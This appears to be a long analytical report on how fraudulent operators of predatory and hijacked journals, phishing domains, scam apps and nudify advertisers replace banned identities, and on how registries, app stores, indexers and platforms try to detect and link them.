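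These counts are estimates. Human experts reviewed only some of the flagged journals, and finding every missed one by hand would have meant reviewing all 13,754 that passed. The labels are also debatable, since DOAJ may remove a journal merely for giving no information about its editorial board. Blacklists also disagree. For each of nine blacklists, *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, 2026) measured what share of the cited journals on the list would also be condemned on other evidence alone. The share was 98% for the best-supported list and zero for three small ones.

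A classifier that does well in testing can still fail on other journals. Chen and colleagues trained an earlier classifier on the text of journal websites and reported a recall of 98%. Šamárek and Martinek recount that when Teixeira da Silva and colleagues tried it on 50 prestigious journals that the *Financial Times* uses in its rankings, it classified 44 of them as suspected predatory journals.

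### What a new title removes

Zhuang, Liang and Acuña do not appear to have tested their classifier on relaunched journals, so we can only infer how it would handle one, based on the features it uses.

| Feature | After a change of title |
|---|---|
| Citations, number of articles, age | Start again from zero |
| Authors' affiliations, h-index and self-citation | Missing at first, but return with the first issues if the same kind of author submits |
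| Editorial board | Stays unless the publisher replaces the editors |
| Website design and code | Stay unless the publisher rebuilds the site |
| Website text | Stays unless the publisher rewrites it |

The version built for large datasets depends mainly on the features in the first two rows, so it is probably weakest just after a relaunch. It may recover fairly quickly, because an author's h-index belongs to the author and is available as soon as the first issue comes out. Citations to the journal take much longer to build up.

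This assumes the relaunched journal also gets a new ISSN, the eight-digit number that identifies a periodical. If it keeps the old number, a database can link the new title to the old record.

A classifier can use the features that survive to learn that a certain style of website is suspicious in general. A screener who has kept copies of blocked sites can also check whether a new site uses the same code as one of them. Acuña told Beadle that he included website code partly because research suggests that some companies use software to produce journals and, when caught, start a new journal on the same code. But the classifier outputs only the probability that a journal is questionable, not who runs it.

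Nobody seems to have measured how journals have responded to the classifier. Journals have had little chance to test themselves against it, because Acuña's company, ReviewerZero AI, offers it only to professionals such as research integrity officers. Byrne thinks that combining so many features may make it harder to game. That is plausible for features such as who submits papers, which a publisher would struggle to change without giving up its customers, but a publisher can add an editorial board page in an hour.

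### How often publishers rebrand

Acuña compares policing these journals to whack-a-mole because a new one appears after each catch, "usually from the same company". The best-documented example is OMICS, a large publisher in Hyderabad, India. The US Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint against it in 2016 for deceiving researchers and hiding fees, and in 2019 a federal court entered a judgment of $50.1 million.

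The judgment was hard to enforce, but the bad publicity did some damage. *Predatory publishers' latest scam* (Siler, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) found that the number of articles published under the OMICS name fell by 40% in the two years after the complaint. It argues that a publisher is better off with no reputation than a bad one. This is the basic economic reason for churn. The paper also found that about 600 of the 737 journals linked from the OMICS website carried other brands, such as Longdom and Hilaris.

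In 2020, OMICS changed hundreds of web addresses and redesigned sites to remove its name, as The Wire Science reported. One drug-safety journal had started under OMICS in 2012, dropped the publisher's logo in 2015 and become a Longdom title in 2019. Yet OMICS still listed the rebranded journals on its own website, and at least one of them, the *Journal of Surgery*, kept its ISSN and its editor-in-chief. Checking ISSNs could therefore have revealed a connection that authors could miss if they looked only at a journal's homepage.

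The new brands have drawn some attention. VUB (2026), a university in Brussels, says that it and the other Flemish universities are examining papers in journals from Longdom, Hilaris and three other imprints that it places under OMICS. They have found papers that misuse researchers' names or affiliations. Downes (2023), in *The phantom of the author*, reports that the imprints have been producing fake articles, mostly pieced together from plagiarised text and published under invented authors' names, and estimates that there could be more than 100,000. A publisher that invents papers can quickly fill a new journal's archive.

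It is much harder to say how common rebranding is. In their review, *Rebranding of Predatory Journals and Conferences*, Martinino, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) called it an efficient way to avoid legal consequences, but noted that no empirical study had followed journals over time. They used "rebranding" broadly, to include buying other publishers and copying papers from established journals. Their main example was also OMICS.

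*Not All 'Predators' are the Same*, a preprint from February 2025, reports that of 2,755 journals from a blacklist called Predatory Reports, 24% (about 660) had become inaccessible after the list named them. (Cabells' much larger blacklist has the same name, and it is unclear from the preprint's abstract whether the journals come from it.) The preprint suggests that some publishers shut down or rebrand to avoid scrutiny. But a journal's website can also go dead because the publisher ran out of money or let the domain lapse, and the abstract reports no attempt to find successors.

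Bolshete, Bolshete and Mate also counted dead websites in *Persistence and Indexing of Predatory Journals and Publishers*. They checked the last version of Beall's own list in late 2024, nearly eight years after he stopped updating it, and found that 617 of 1,310 journals (47%) no longer had a working site. This doesn't show whether the journals closed or changed names, because the number of dead sites would grow over time either way.

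The OMICS case suggests that such a count can be wrong in both directions. Anyone checking old addresses would think a journal that had moved was dead, even if it was still publishing under the same title, and would miss a journal that had changed its brand but kept its address. A proper test would take the journals that disappeared and search for their ISSNs, editors, papers and website code among journals that are still running. It would also need the closure rate for small legitimate journals, since some of those disappear every year too. Until somebody does this, the 24% is best treated as an upper limit on rebranding that leaves a dead site behind.

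### Cloned journals

Some operators copy a journal that already has a reputation. They set up a website with its title and ISSN, invite submissions and collect the fees. Researchers call these copies hijacked journals. *Fake scientific journals are here to stay* (Orduña-Malea, 2025) puts the usual fee at about €500 to €2,000 or more. According to the paper, some operators target a journal that has no website, some register a web address that resembles the real one, and some buy the journal's own domain after it expires.

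Cloning a journal is impersonation, but it becomes churn when the operator moves from one clone to the next. Anna Abalkina, who tracks these sites, told Retraction Watch that some operators run a clone until somebody detects the fraud, then abandon the address. The next clone takes on the record of a journal that may have been publishing for decades, so a newcomer penalty based on the journal's age would miss it unless the screener also checked the website's age.

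Abalkina estimates that some clones whose papers got into Scopus could earn over $1 million within several months. At $1,000 a paper, that would take about a thousand papers. A clone costs little to set up, and operators find customers through mass email or paper mills, businesses that sell ready-made papers and authorships. Some operators have posed as editors and persuaded Scopus to link to their fake sites.

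Abalkina and Retraction Watch keep a public list, the Hijacked Journal Checker. It had just over 100 entries when it started in May 2022 and passed 400 in late 2025. Abalkina estimates that it grows by 70 to 80 clones a year. The list keeps expired sites so that anyone who later finds a strange citation can learn what happened.

A clone can keep operating after it is added to the list. Pallás, Dadkhah and Dávid (2026), in *Hijacked medical journals and the risk to scholarly integrity*, examined 380 already detected clones and found more than half still active. Visitors came mainly through email, search engines and AI tools. The people who detect clones generally can't take them down, and registrars, the companies that sell web addresses, often won't act without a court decision. Springer's lawyers quickly closed a clone of the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, but a small journal may have no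 lawyers. The break-even rule depends on how long an identity keeps earning, and many clones keep earning well after detection.

### How investigators connect clones

A new clone needs back issues to look convincing. Writing hundreds of fake papers takes time, so operators copy existing ones, often putting the same papers on several sites. Abalkina searched for these duplicates and found more than 60 clone domains, according to Retraction Watch's account of the Checker's methods. Abalkina also used the search to predict two clone sites before they began operating or earned anything.

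Investigators also compare website templates, since operators tend to reuse a layout. A shared template alone is weaker evidence than a duplicated archive, because honest journals share publishing software too. Other signs help expose a clone but do not show who is behind it. The number of papers a database indexes under the journal's name may jump within a few months, or the papers may attract citations from unrelated fields. The Checker's investigators then examine the title, ISSN, domain registration, editorial board and archive before deciding.

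Links between sites can also help identify cloned journals. Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid (2026), in *Identifying undetected hijacked journals in medical science*, followed the outbound links of six known clones of medical journals and found four more suspected ones. They think the same people may run the whole network. The result is promising, but the sample is small, and a link doesn't prove shared ownership. Clones often link to real journals to look credible, so someone has to check each destination.

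A shared title is poor evidence that two cloned journals have the same operator. Retraction Watch's *How many times can a journal be hijacked?* describes at least five clones of the *Seybold Report*, a trade publication about graphic arts technology. An Indian network created the first in 2020 and used it until 2021. Different networks target the same journals because they all want titles that are in Scopus or Web of Science and have no big publisher to defend them, so five clones of one journal may have five operators. Identical archives are better evidence. If clones of a chemistry journal and a history journal have the same archive, they probably have the same operator.

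Matching by name can also hurt innocent journals. Florath's study of citations in scientific preprints included an audit of references that software had labelled predatory. Among those that carried an ISSN, 39% had a different ISSN from the blacklisted journal they had been matched to. Comparing ISSNs catches that mistake, but if a clone has copied its victim's ISSN, a screener has to compare web addresses to tell the two apart.

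Šamárek and Martinek argue that the more basic weakness of most detection methods is judging one journal at a time, which misses shared authors and circular citations that show up only across many journals. They propose mapping authors, papers, journals and publishers as a single network and searching it for unusual clusters. This would help most against operators who reuse people and papers, because a publisher that started again with new ones would leave much less to find.

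### Buying an indexed journal

A publisher can buy a real journal, along with its ISSN and its place in the databases. This is the trade in names that Tadelis modelled. Martín-Martín and Delgado López-Cózar collected purchase offers of $250,000 to $400,000 that editors had received and made public. They found that one network of companies has acquired at least 36 journals since 2020. After the sale, many of these journals introduced fees or raised them steeply, and often published far more papers.

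The price makes sense if the databases are slow to react. At $1,000 a paper, a $300,000 journal pays for itself after 300 papers, ignoring running costs. According to *Science's spam epidemic*, published by the SNSF, a company bought *Experimental & Clinical Cardiology* in 2013, and the journal's output rose from 63 papers to more than 1,000 within a year. At that rate, a journal would publish 300 papers in less than four months. Oxbridge Publishing House bought *Comunicar*, a highly ranked Spanish journal, in 2023, and it stayed in Web of Science until November 2024.

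Delisting a journal may end its business without recovering the money it took in. *Tobacco Regulatory Science* changed hands at least twice from 2019 onward, and after one sale it handled as many articles in two months as it had before in two or three years. Web of Science and Scopus stopped covering it after a 2021 issue. New issues later stopped appearing on its website, and by January 2025 the domain was hosting gambling content.

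Templates and duplicate archives are less useful here, because the journal and its old papers are real. Martín-Martín and Delgado López-Cózar used company registers, archived web pages and invoices instead. Oxbridge Publishing House has no apparent tie to Oxford or Cambridge. It claimed on its website that it had operated since 2004, but according to the British company register it was founded in September 2022. Three other academic publishing companies shared its address in Solihull, and one of them had the same director. Invoices from a Malaysian firm, Intellectual Edge Consultancy, included an email address that this director had used in academic papers. The two researchers conclude that the British and Malaysian firms are working together.

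None of this evidence depends on the quality of the papers, so a database could look for it as soon as a journal changes owner. Reputable publishers also buy journals all the time, so the database would still have to decide how to respond to the sale. A fresh review after each sale would be less drastic than removal and would stop a buyer from automatically inheriting the old owner's good standing, but it would burden honest buyers and the databases' staff.

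The sale of *Kurdish Studies* shows how a journal's record can pass to people who did not build it. Its small British publisher sold it in 2022 without telling the editors, who resigned and warned that later issues had not gone through peer review. Within about six months, the journal's website had named three different publishers. The editors founded a replacement, *Kurdish Studies Journal*, with the publisher Brill, but they had to start again as newcomers because the buyer kept the original name and the record they had built since 2013.

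## Spam and phishing domains

To relaunch a phishing page, which imitates a bank or a delivery firm to collect passwords, an operator needs little more than a new domain name, and some names sell for 49 cents. Interisle (2026), a consulting firm that studies cybercrime, counted 85 million domains created in 2025 under generic endings such as .com and .top. By May 2026, 8.5 million of them were on blocklists.

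### From registration to abandonment

Each domain ending has a registry, the company that keeps the master list of names under that ending. Verisign runs .com, for example. Registrars such as GoDaddy and Namecheap sell names to the public and set the retail price. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the domain name system, sets rules on abuse for the generic endings through its contracts with registries and registrars. It has no such contracts with the registries of country endings such as .de.

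A buyer points the new domain at a server, puts up a page and sends links to it. If somebody reports the page or a scanner finds it, an organisation such as Spamhaus may add the domain to a blocklist. Email providers, browsers and networks that use the list then stop their users from reaching the domain. It keeps working for everybody else until the registrar or registry suspends it. The buyer moves to another name and lets the old one expire. The renewal rate for .bond domains in 2025 was 0.5%, compared with 67% across all generic endings.

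Some phishing pages sit on hacked websites without the owners' knowledge. These cases aren't churn, and suspending the domain would punish the victim. Interisle estimates that operators bought about 98% of the listed domains themselves. The share was 77% in its *Phishing Landscape 2025* (2025), which covers only phishing.

Not everyone accepts blocklists as a measure of abuse. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* objects that a listing reflects a domain's reputation and isn't evidence a registrar can act on. Interisle's side defends the data as reliable in *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*, also on CircleID. The two sides disagree partly about spam, which ICANN counts as abuse only when it delivers a more serious threat, such as phishing or malware. Among domains created in early 2025, blocklists named about six times as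 many for spam as for phishing.

Blocklists also miss many domains. In May 2025 the United States sanctioned FUNNULL, a network that hosts scam and gambling sites, and the FBI published more than 332,000 domains it had found on the network. Only 56.6% of them ever appeared on the blocklists that Interisle follows.

### How long a malicious domain lasts

The break-even rule depends on how long a domain can earn money before somebody stops it, and the available measurements cover only parts of that time. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* put the median time from creation to first detection at 60 days, but a domain may be idle for much of that period. Interisle found 2.32 million domains that were created in 2024 but not added to blocklists until between June and December 2025, when they were at least five months old.

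Some operators leave domains unused for months because filters treat new ones as riskier. The registration fee covers a full year, so waiting costs nothing extra.

Phishing domains can be suspended quickly after they are listed. Nosyk and colleagues checked such domains repeatedly from the moment of listing and found that they stayed up for another 61 minutes on average, and nearly 18 hours at most. The researchers also reported 768 domains to the registrars, but this made no visible difference, as those domains lasted 70 minutes.

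But the sample contains only domains that a registrar or registry suspended within a month, because the researchers used suspension as evidence that a domain was malicious. Interisle's case studies suggest that many listed domains are never suspended. Of 76,892 listed .loan domains, only about 7% had gone offline before their first anniversary. By September 2025, the figure was 16% for listed .pink domains and 9% for .gift.

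Nearly half of the phishing domains that Nosyk and colleagues studied cost $2 or less. Suppose a $2 domain earns nothing before it is listed and then stays up for the average 61 minutes. Under the rule *rL* > *c*, it pays for itself if it earns more than $2 in that time, or about $47 a day. If it stays up for the median 60 days, 3.3 cents a day is enough. Halving the 61 minutes only means that the domain has to earn the $2 in about half an hour.

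Hosting and mass mailing add to *c*, but a scam can bring in far more. American victims of investment scams on sites linked to FUNNULL reported average losses of over $150,000, enough to buy 75,000 domains at $2 each.

### Buying in bulk

At these prices, operators buy far more names than they need at any one time. On 25 November 2025, the Japanese registrar GMO sold 10,848 .bond domains in just over five hours. All had meaningless names, and all were later blocklisted. GMO was offering .bond domains for about 75 cents each around that time, so the set would have cost roughly $8,100.

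How common batch registration is depends on how a batch is defined. *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches*, by Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues, examined 16.6 million domains created in the first quarter of 2025. It grouped domains that shared a registrar and name servers (the machines that direct visitors to a site) and were created seconds apart, then kept groups of 10 to 1,000 domains with similar names. Interisle's 2026 study counts ten or more listed domains from one registrar as a batch if no more than ten minutes pass between consecutive registrations.

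| Study | Domains covered | Share bought in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Cheadle and colleagues | New domains listed for phishing | 24% |
| Cheadle and colleagues | New domains listed for spam | 46% |
| Interisle, *Phishing Landscape 2025* | All phishing domains, including hacked ones | 37% |
| Interisle, 2026 | All listed domains created in 2025 | 88% |

The 88% figure may be too high. The registrar Dynadot alone sold about a million of the listed domains in 2025, or two a minute on average, so a ten-minute rule could easily group purchases by different people. Interisle reports that domains in a set usually share name servers and naming patterns, which makes such errors less likely. It also thinks its method misses small sets and purchases spread over a longer time.

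Many honest customers also buy in bulk, including web hosts and companies that manage large portfolios of names. In Cheadle and colleagues' data, 16% of all new domains were registered in batches. About 24% of these were on spam lists, compared with 8% of all new domains. Batch registration is therefore a useful warning sign, but if a registrar refused every batch, about three-quarters of the domains it stopped would not be on spam lists.

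Domains registered in batches are much easier to link to one another. The number of .loan domains grew from 7,000 in January 2024 to 132,000 in September 2025, and Interisle attributes at least 100,000 of those to FUNNULL. Many of the names were numbers, covering much of the sequence from 00001.loan to 99999.loan. Interisle started from the listed domains and looked for others with the same registrar, hosting and naming pattern that were registered at around the same time. It found 31,777 more, all of which were still online in September 2025.

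### Predicting abuse at registration

A new domain has no track record, so a screener who wants to stop it before its first use has to judge it by its registration details. The best-known attempt is PREDATOR, which Hao and colleagues published in 2016. Its inputs include the registrar, the name servers, the time of registration, the text of the name and whether the name had an earlier owner. It also counts how many names the same registrar sold in the same five minutes and measures how similar they are.

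Hao and colleagues trained a classifier on registration records for .com and .net, treating domains that were later blocklisted as malicious. It caught 70% of the malicious domains and wrongly flagged 0.35% of the legitimate ones. At the same rates, screening every generic domain created in 2025 would have caught about 5.9 million malicious domains and wrongly flagged about 270,000 legitimate ones, if Interisle's 10% is right. Automatically blocking that many honest customers would be hard to defend, but delaying them for a manual check might be acceptable.

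Researchers have since lost access to some of the most useful data. Public records used to name the buyer of a domain, but registrars and privacy services have usually hidden those details since the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect. Some country registries can still see them, and Nosyk and colleagues report that the registries for .eu, .nl and .be use machine learning to spot suspicious registrations. Earlier research on .eu traced 80% of malicious registrations to 20 campaigns, some of which gave street addresses that did not exist in the country named.

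ICANN's latest study, from October 2026, used public data to search for related domains, or relatives, of newly registered domains that blocklists had added in one week of September 2025. According to OSIR's *ICANN* (2026), 16% had a relative with the same registrar and name servers created within seconds, and 33% had one created within hours. An overlapping 18% had a relative that came online at the same IP address within hours. A model then compared the names to remove coincidental matches. In all, 56.4% of the malicious domains had at least one relative.

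Finding a related domain often comes too late to help. CircleID's *ICANN Study Links 56% of Malicious Domains to Related Registrations* reports that, given how slowly data currently arrives, ICANN's method could have caught only 4.6% of the sample earlier than the blocklists did. This figure isn't directly comparable with PREDATOR's 70%, because PREDATOR assesses each domain on its first day, while ICANN's method can start only after a malicious domain is known. The 4.6% is still a better guide to what an outside observer can do today, though ICANN expects faster data to raise it.

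Operators can also make their domains harder to group by spreading out their purchases. According to research that Nosyk and colleagues cite, models based on bulk patterns fail if an operator buys over several days with pauses in between. FUNNULL already did something similar across registrars and endings. The FBI tied it to both 12529.loan and 12538.loans. The endings .loan and .loans are separate, and the two names came from different registrars 27 days apart. A person who reads the names side by side can see the connection, but neither registrar had both.

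OSIR, a registrar that sells through automated tools, warns that the signals in ICANN's method look much like ordinary automation. OSIR has a commercial interest in saying so, but the large number of unlisted domains in batches supports the warning.

### What attracts phishers to a registrar

In the ICANN-funded INFERMAL study, Nosyk and colleagues investigated why malicious registrations cluster at certain registrars and domain endings. They matched 14,474 phishing domains to daily records of the prices and services of 31 registrars. They also opened accounts themselves to see which registrars checked contact details. Their main model covers 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending, such as .com at GoDaddy, and relates the number of phishing domains in each to 14 features.

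| Feature | Associated change in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Automated registration or account creation | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each $1 of discount | +49% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% |
| Each $1 off the registration price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% |
| Bank transfers accepted | −74% |
| Free security certificates | −81% |

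The 49% estimate is for promotional discounts, and the estimate for the registration price itself is much smaller. However, the study's abstract, and Interisle after it, apply the 49% to any price cut.

These results don't prove cause. Free certificates are a reason for caution, because most phishing sites use certificates and it is hard to see why giving them away would deter phishers. Registrars that include them probably differ in other ways that the model doesn't capture. The 14 features also omit each registrar's total domain sales. A large registrar may offer automated registration and also have many phishing domains simply because it has many customers, which could account for some of the 401%.

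A second model addresses part of this problem by comparing the phishing domains with about 15,400 benign ones. Only discounts and restrictions distinguished the two groups. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by 1.3%, and restrictions lowered them by 19%. Registration price and payment method no longer made a difference. Low prices apparently attract honest customers almost as much as phishers, so raising prices would drive away many of both.

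Changes over time would be better evidence, but registries often change several things at once. For instance, when the Chinese registry raised the price of .cn domains, it also introduced new document requirements, so nobody can say which change sent spammers elsewhere. Growth need not bring unusual levels of abuse. The .xyz ending nearly doubled to 8.7 million domains in 2025, and only 3.8% of its new registrations appeared on blocklists, although Interisle could not establish what its registry did differently. Restrictions have the best support because they were associated with less abuse in both models.

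### Payment as a choke point

If names are too plentiful to control, a defender can look for something scarcer to control. Levchenko and colleagues made this argument in *Click Trajectories* (2011), a study of spam that advertised drugs, replica goods and software. They traced the adverts through their domains and hosting, and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks took the money. A handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the advertised products.

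An operator can replace a domain in minutes, but opening a new merchant account requires a bank willing to process card payments for the business. One account may serve thousands of domains. Closing it stops the income from all of them, so starting again costs much more than buying a new domain.

In a follow-up study, *Priceless* (2012), McCoy and colleagues tracked sellers of counterfeit drugs and software for two years while brand owners and card networks were getting the sellers' accounts closed. The closures hurt the sellers substantially, although they adapted by moving to other banks and screening orders to detect investigators.

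The payment choke point that Levchenko and colleagues found still exists for sellers who need card payments, such as those selling counterfeit pills. It does little against phishing and investment scams, which now use many of the domains. Phishers who steal passwords sell nothing, and victims of the investment scams on FUNNULL's network pay in cryptocurrency, so neither the phishers nor the scammers have a merchant account for a card network to close.

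Operators still have to pay for their domain names. Interisle suspects that many use real money rather than stolen cards, because fraud on that scale would cause losses that registrars would act to stop. Registrars can also get refunds for domains they delete within days of sale, but they seem to make little use of this. Interisle says further study is needed on how criminals pay and how those payments pass fraud checks.

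Domain sellers are also fairly concentrated. Five registrars sold half of the listed domains created in 2025, and eight companies ran the domain endings, such as .loan, for about 92% of them. Pressure on a few firms could therefore have a large effect, at least until operators move elsewhere. But even legal pressure has not worked reliably so far. After the US sanctions, FUNNULL registered thousands more .loan domains, including large numbers through US registrars.

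### ICANN's proposed rules

A registrar can see account and payment details that outside researchers cannot. ICANN's contracts require it to act on a domain once it has evidence of phishing or similar abuse, but they don't require it to check the same customer's other domains. An operator who buys 20 domains for $40 can therefore lose them one at a time, at $2 each. If the registrar suspended all 20 when it caught the first, that first detection would cost the operator the full $40.

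In August, the GNSO, ICANN's policy body for generic domains, published its *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026). The report proposes requiring a registrar with evidence of abuse on one domain to check for others connected to it through the account, contact details, name servers or naming pattern. Hacked domains would not trigger a check. The registrar would have to act "promptly", with no fixed deadline, and keep records showing that it had done so.

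The duty would cover only domains at the same registrar, so an operator who splits purchases evenly among five registrars would lose only a fifth of the domains at a time. Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* reports that ICANN's governmental committee suggested in October 2026 that registrars also share information with each other. The committee wants the checks in force before the next round of new endings goes live, and it wants registrars to verify a buyer's contact details before a domain works. Registrars currently have 15 days to do this, and a phishing page can do its damage in far less time.

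Commenters mostly support the checks but worry about false links. NCSG (2025), which represents non-commercial users, warned of mass suspensions based on association alone. Unrelated customers can look connected because they use the same reseller or privacy service. One commenter quoted in CircleID's *ICANN Commenters Urge Limits on Proposed Domain Abuse Checks* wants a link to justify only an investigation, with separate evidence required for any suspension. This would protect innocent customers, but it weakens the $40 calculation, because unused domains contain little evidence of abuse.

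The Registrar Stakeholder Group's *RrSG Public Comment* (2025) supported policy work on the checks but warned that a detailed rule could show people how to avoid detection. Registrars also refuse to treat a blocklisting as proof, because some lists add a domain after a single unreviewed report.

A separate policy process will deal with automated buying. *ICANN rules could hamper agentic AI domain regs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a draft charter under which new or untrusted accounts could not register domains at scale until they had shown "basic trustworthiness". This newcomer penalty is fairly mild, since it would hardly affect someone who wants a single domain. The draft doesn't name any technology, so it would also cover AI agents that buy domains.

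Opinions differ on whether automation is the right target. Meta told ICANN that automated access is only part of the problem and that the policy should address abusive bulk registration itself, according to ICANN's (2025) summary of comments. The registrars agree that limits on automated tools are reasonable, but expect criminals to get around them with scripts or forced labour. They prefer limits based on an account's age and abuse record to identity checks, which they say they are not equipped to do. They also insist that ICANN has no authority to impose price barriers. Murphy expects no approved policy before the end of 2027 and thinks the rules may take effect a year later.

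## Scam apps and their developer accounts

Google Play and Apple's App Store screen both the app and the developer account that submits it. They can inspect the product before listing it, whereas a domain registrar sells a name before anyone knows how the buyer will use it.

### Two screens

App stores begin by screening an app's content and behaviour. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes and keeps checking after publication, with AI models helping its human reviewers. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) describes a similar mix of AI and human review, including software that compares apps with one another and flags suspicious changes in updates. Checks after publication matter because an app can be harmless when it passes review. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had entered the store as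 ordinary games or utilities, such as calculators, and then changed to commit fraud.

In the second screen, the store checks the developer, and it can refuse an enrolment or terminate an account later. If Google removes a single app, the developer usually keeps the account and can submit another. Under Google's rules, termination removes all of the account's apps from the store, stops the developer from publishing anything new, and permanently suspends any related developer accounts.

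Even then, the operator still has the code and can upload it again from a new account with a different name and icon. Google charges $25 to open a developer account, and Apple charges $99 a year. A scammer whose app lasted a month has few ratings or users to lose with the account, unlike an honest developer who has built them up over years. Google requires new personal accounts to run a two-week test with at least 12 testers before they can publish to everyone, but an operator can complete this in advance on spare accounts.

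### Counting bans

Apple and Google publish yearly totals. The table's figures for Google's earlier years come from TechSpot and from Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*.

| | Google 2023 | Google 2024 | Google 2025 | Apple 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps or submissions rejected | 2.28 million | 2.36 million | 1.75 million | over 2 million |
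| Developer enrolments refused | not given | not given | not given | 138,000 |
| Developer accounts terminated | 333,000 | 158,000 | 80,000 | 193,000 |

The totals in the first row aren't comparable, because Apple's includes nearly 800,000 updates to existing apps. Google's terminations (last row) fell by three-quarters in two years, which Google takes as a sign that its checks discourage bad developers. Apple's terminations rose from about 146,000 in 2024, and Apple presents the larger number as evidence of decisive action. Either company could be right, but we can't tell from a count of bans.

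This is because the number of bans is the number of operators times the average number of accounts each one loses, and neither is known. Google's 80,000 bans could represent 80,000 people who each tried once and gave up, or about 670 operators who were in the store all year and each went through 120 accounts, as the operator in the three-day example did.

Better detection can also raise or lower the number of bans. The operator in that example pays $10 for an account that earns $20 a day. If the store cuts detection time from three days to one, the operator still makes money but loses 365 accounts a year, so bans triple. If the store then cuts detection time to ten hours, each account earns about $8, which is less than it costs, so the operator quits and bans fall to zero. Halfway through this improvement, the store's scam problem would seem to be getting worse. A store that stopped looking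 for scams would also report fewer bans.

Some bans are mistakes. Phillip Shoemaker, the former head of Apple's App Review team, says several developers have told him that Apple wrongly accused them of fraud and closed their accounts without giving evidence, according to mobilegamer.biz's *App Store fraud crackdown wrongly nukes accounts and withholds millions from devs*. He also says Apple is withholding millions of dollars in payouts. These claims come from the developers themselves, and nobody outside Apple can say how common such errors are.

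The annual figures would be more useful if they included the share of terminated accounts that the store had linked to an earlier ban, and how long the operators behind those accounts had stayed away.

### Eighty-seven investment apps

In April 2024 Google sued Yunfeng Sun of Shenzhen and Hongnam Cheung of Hong Kong, whom it accused of returning to its app store for years. Google alleged that they had uploaded at least 87 fraudulent apps since 2019, or roughly one every three weeks. Law360's *Google LLC v. Sun et al* (2024) lists the case under racketeering, in federal court in New York.

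Many of the apps posed as cryptocurrency exchanges. According to The Record's *Google sues alleged developers of fraudulent crypto investment apps*, the men or their agents sent strangers text messages seemingly meant for someone else, befriended those who replied, and eventually persuaded them to install an app and deposit money. The app showed a healthy balance, but users who tried to withdraw it got nothing. The Block's *Google sues two developers for putting 87 fraudulent crypto apps* reports that some apps then required a further 10% to 30% in fees. Another app, Starlight, was aimed at Ghana, where the alleged operators opened an office in Hohoe and promised people money for watching YouTube videos.

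Both of Google's screens failed at first. The complaint alleges that the men gave false information about their identities, their locations and what their apps did. DL News' *Google sues Chinese app developers, claims thousands duped in pig-butchering scam* reports that Google removed apps such as TionRT and SkypeWallet after users complained, so it detected the scams only after people had lost money and realised it. After removals, the men allegedly created more apps with "new aliases and infrastructure", according to the complaint as quoted by the South China Morning Post.

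About 100,000 users downloaded the apps, including 8,700 in the United States, according to the complaint as quoted in Blockworks' *Google files lawsuit against alleged crypto scammers*. Several news reports said the apps had defrauded 100,000 people, but some of those who downloaded them may never have deposited anything. Google put individual losses at between $100 and tens of thousands of dollars, and said one SkypeWallet user had lost more than $75,000. The complaint gives no total for losses.

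The business is profitable even under very cautious assumptions. If one downloader in a hundred lost the minimum of $100, the apps took in $100,000, or about $1,150 each. At Google's $25 fee, that would pay for 46 developer accounts per app, and the single SkypeWallet loss would pay for 3,000.

Google traced the apps to Sun and Cheung through public data and the YouTube and Google Voice accounts used in the scams. Unlike the rental platforms in the Goel case, Google also ran the phone and video services that held the evidence. A smaller app store would have had to ask other companies for it, probably with a court order.

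Neither man answered the suit. BehindMLM's *Google secures default judgment against OTCAI app scammers* reports that the court entered a default judgment on 17 October 2024. The judgment permanently bars both men from using any Google service. It awards no money, although Google said it had spent more than $75,000 investigating them. To enforce the order, Google still has to recognise the men if they come back under other names.

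BehindMLM, a blog that tracks pyramid and Ponzi schemes, expected the injunction to achieve little and saw no slowdown in new apps of this type. It describes the apps as clones of one another that probably take under an hour to set up. Most also spread as files that victims install directly from the web, where a ban from Google Play has no effect.

### CrushAI's advertisers and domains

CrushAI used AI to turn photographs of real people into fake nude images. It found its customers largely through adverts on Facebook and Instagram, although their owner, Meta, prohibits such adverts. In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind CrushAI, Joy Timeline HK Limited, in Hong Kong. According to Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025), Meta sued to stop the company from advertising after it had repeatedly got around Meta's reviews.

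*Meta sues maker of explicit deepfake app for dodging its rules* (Duffy) reports that, according to the complaint, more than 87,000 adverts had broken Meta's rules by February 2025. At least 170 business accounts bought them, an average of about 500 each, and more than 55 users managed the roughly 135 Facebook pages that displayed them. Indicator, a newsletter that investigates online deception, had also seen the network use dozens of web domains.

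An advert of this kind depends on three separate identities, an advertiser account, a page and a domain. If Meta blocks only the domain or only the account, the advertiser can replace it and keep using the other. To stop the business, Meta has to connect all three. It says it has begun to do so with methods it developed against coordinated fake accounts, and that it broke up four networks of nudify advertisers in the first half of 2025. It also shares the web addresses it blocks with other technology companies, and sent them more than 3,800 addresses between late March and June 2025.

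Meta was well placed to hurt CrushAI's operator, because earlier press reports said 90% of CrushAI's traffic came from Meta's platforms. Few operators in the other cases relied so heavily on one company. But the day before Meta announced the suit, Indicator easily found 13 live adverts for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for its competitors.

Fifteen months later, in September 2026, Indicator reported that at least 11,336 adverts for nudify sites had appeared on Meta's platforms since February. Meta eventually removed about 86% of them and took no action on 1,616. The count covers the whole nudify trade, so Joy Timeline may have had little or nothing to do with these adverts.

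More than half of them, 5,909, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. Those advertisers had made little effort to change their identities. Checking against a list of known domains would have caught many of their adverts without a classifier or sophisticated linking.

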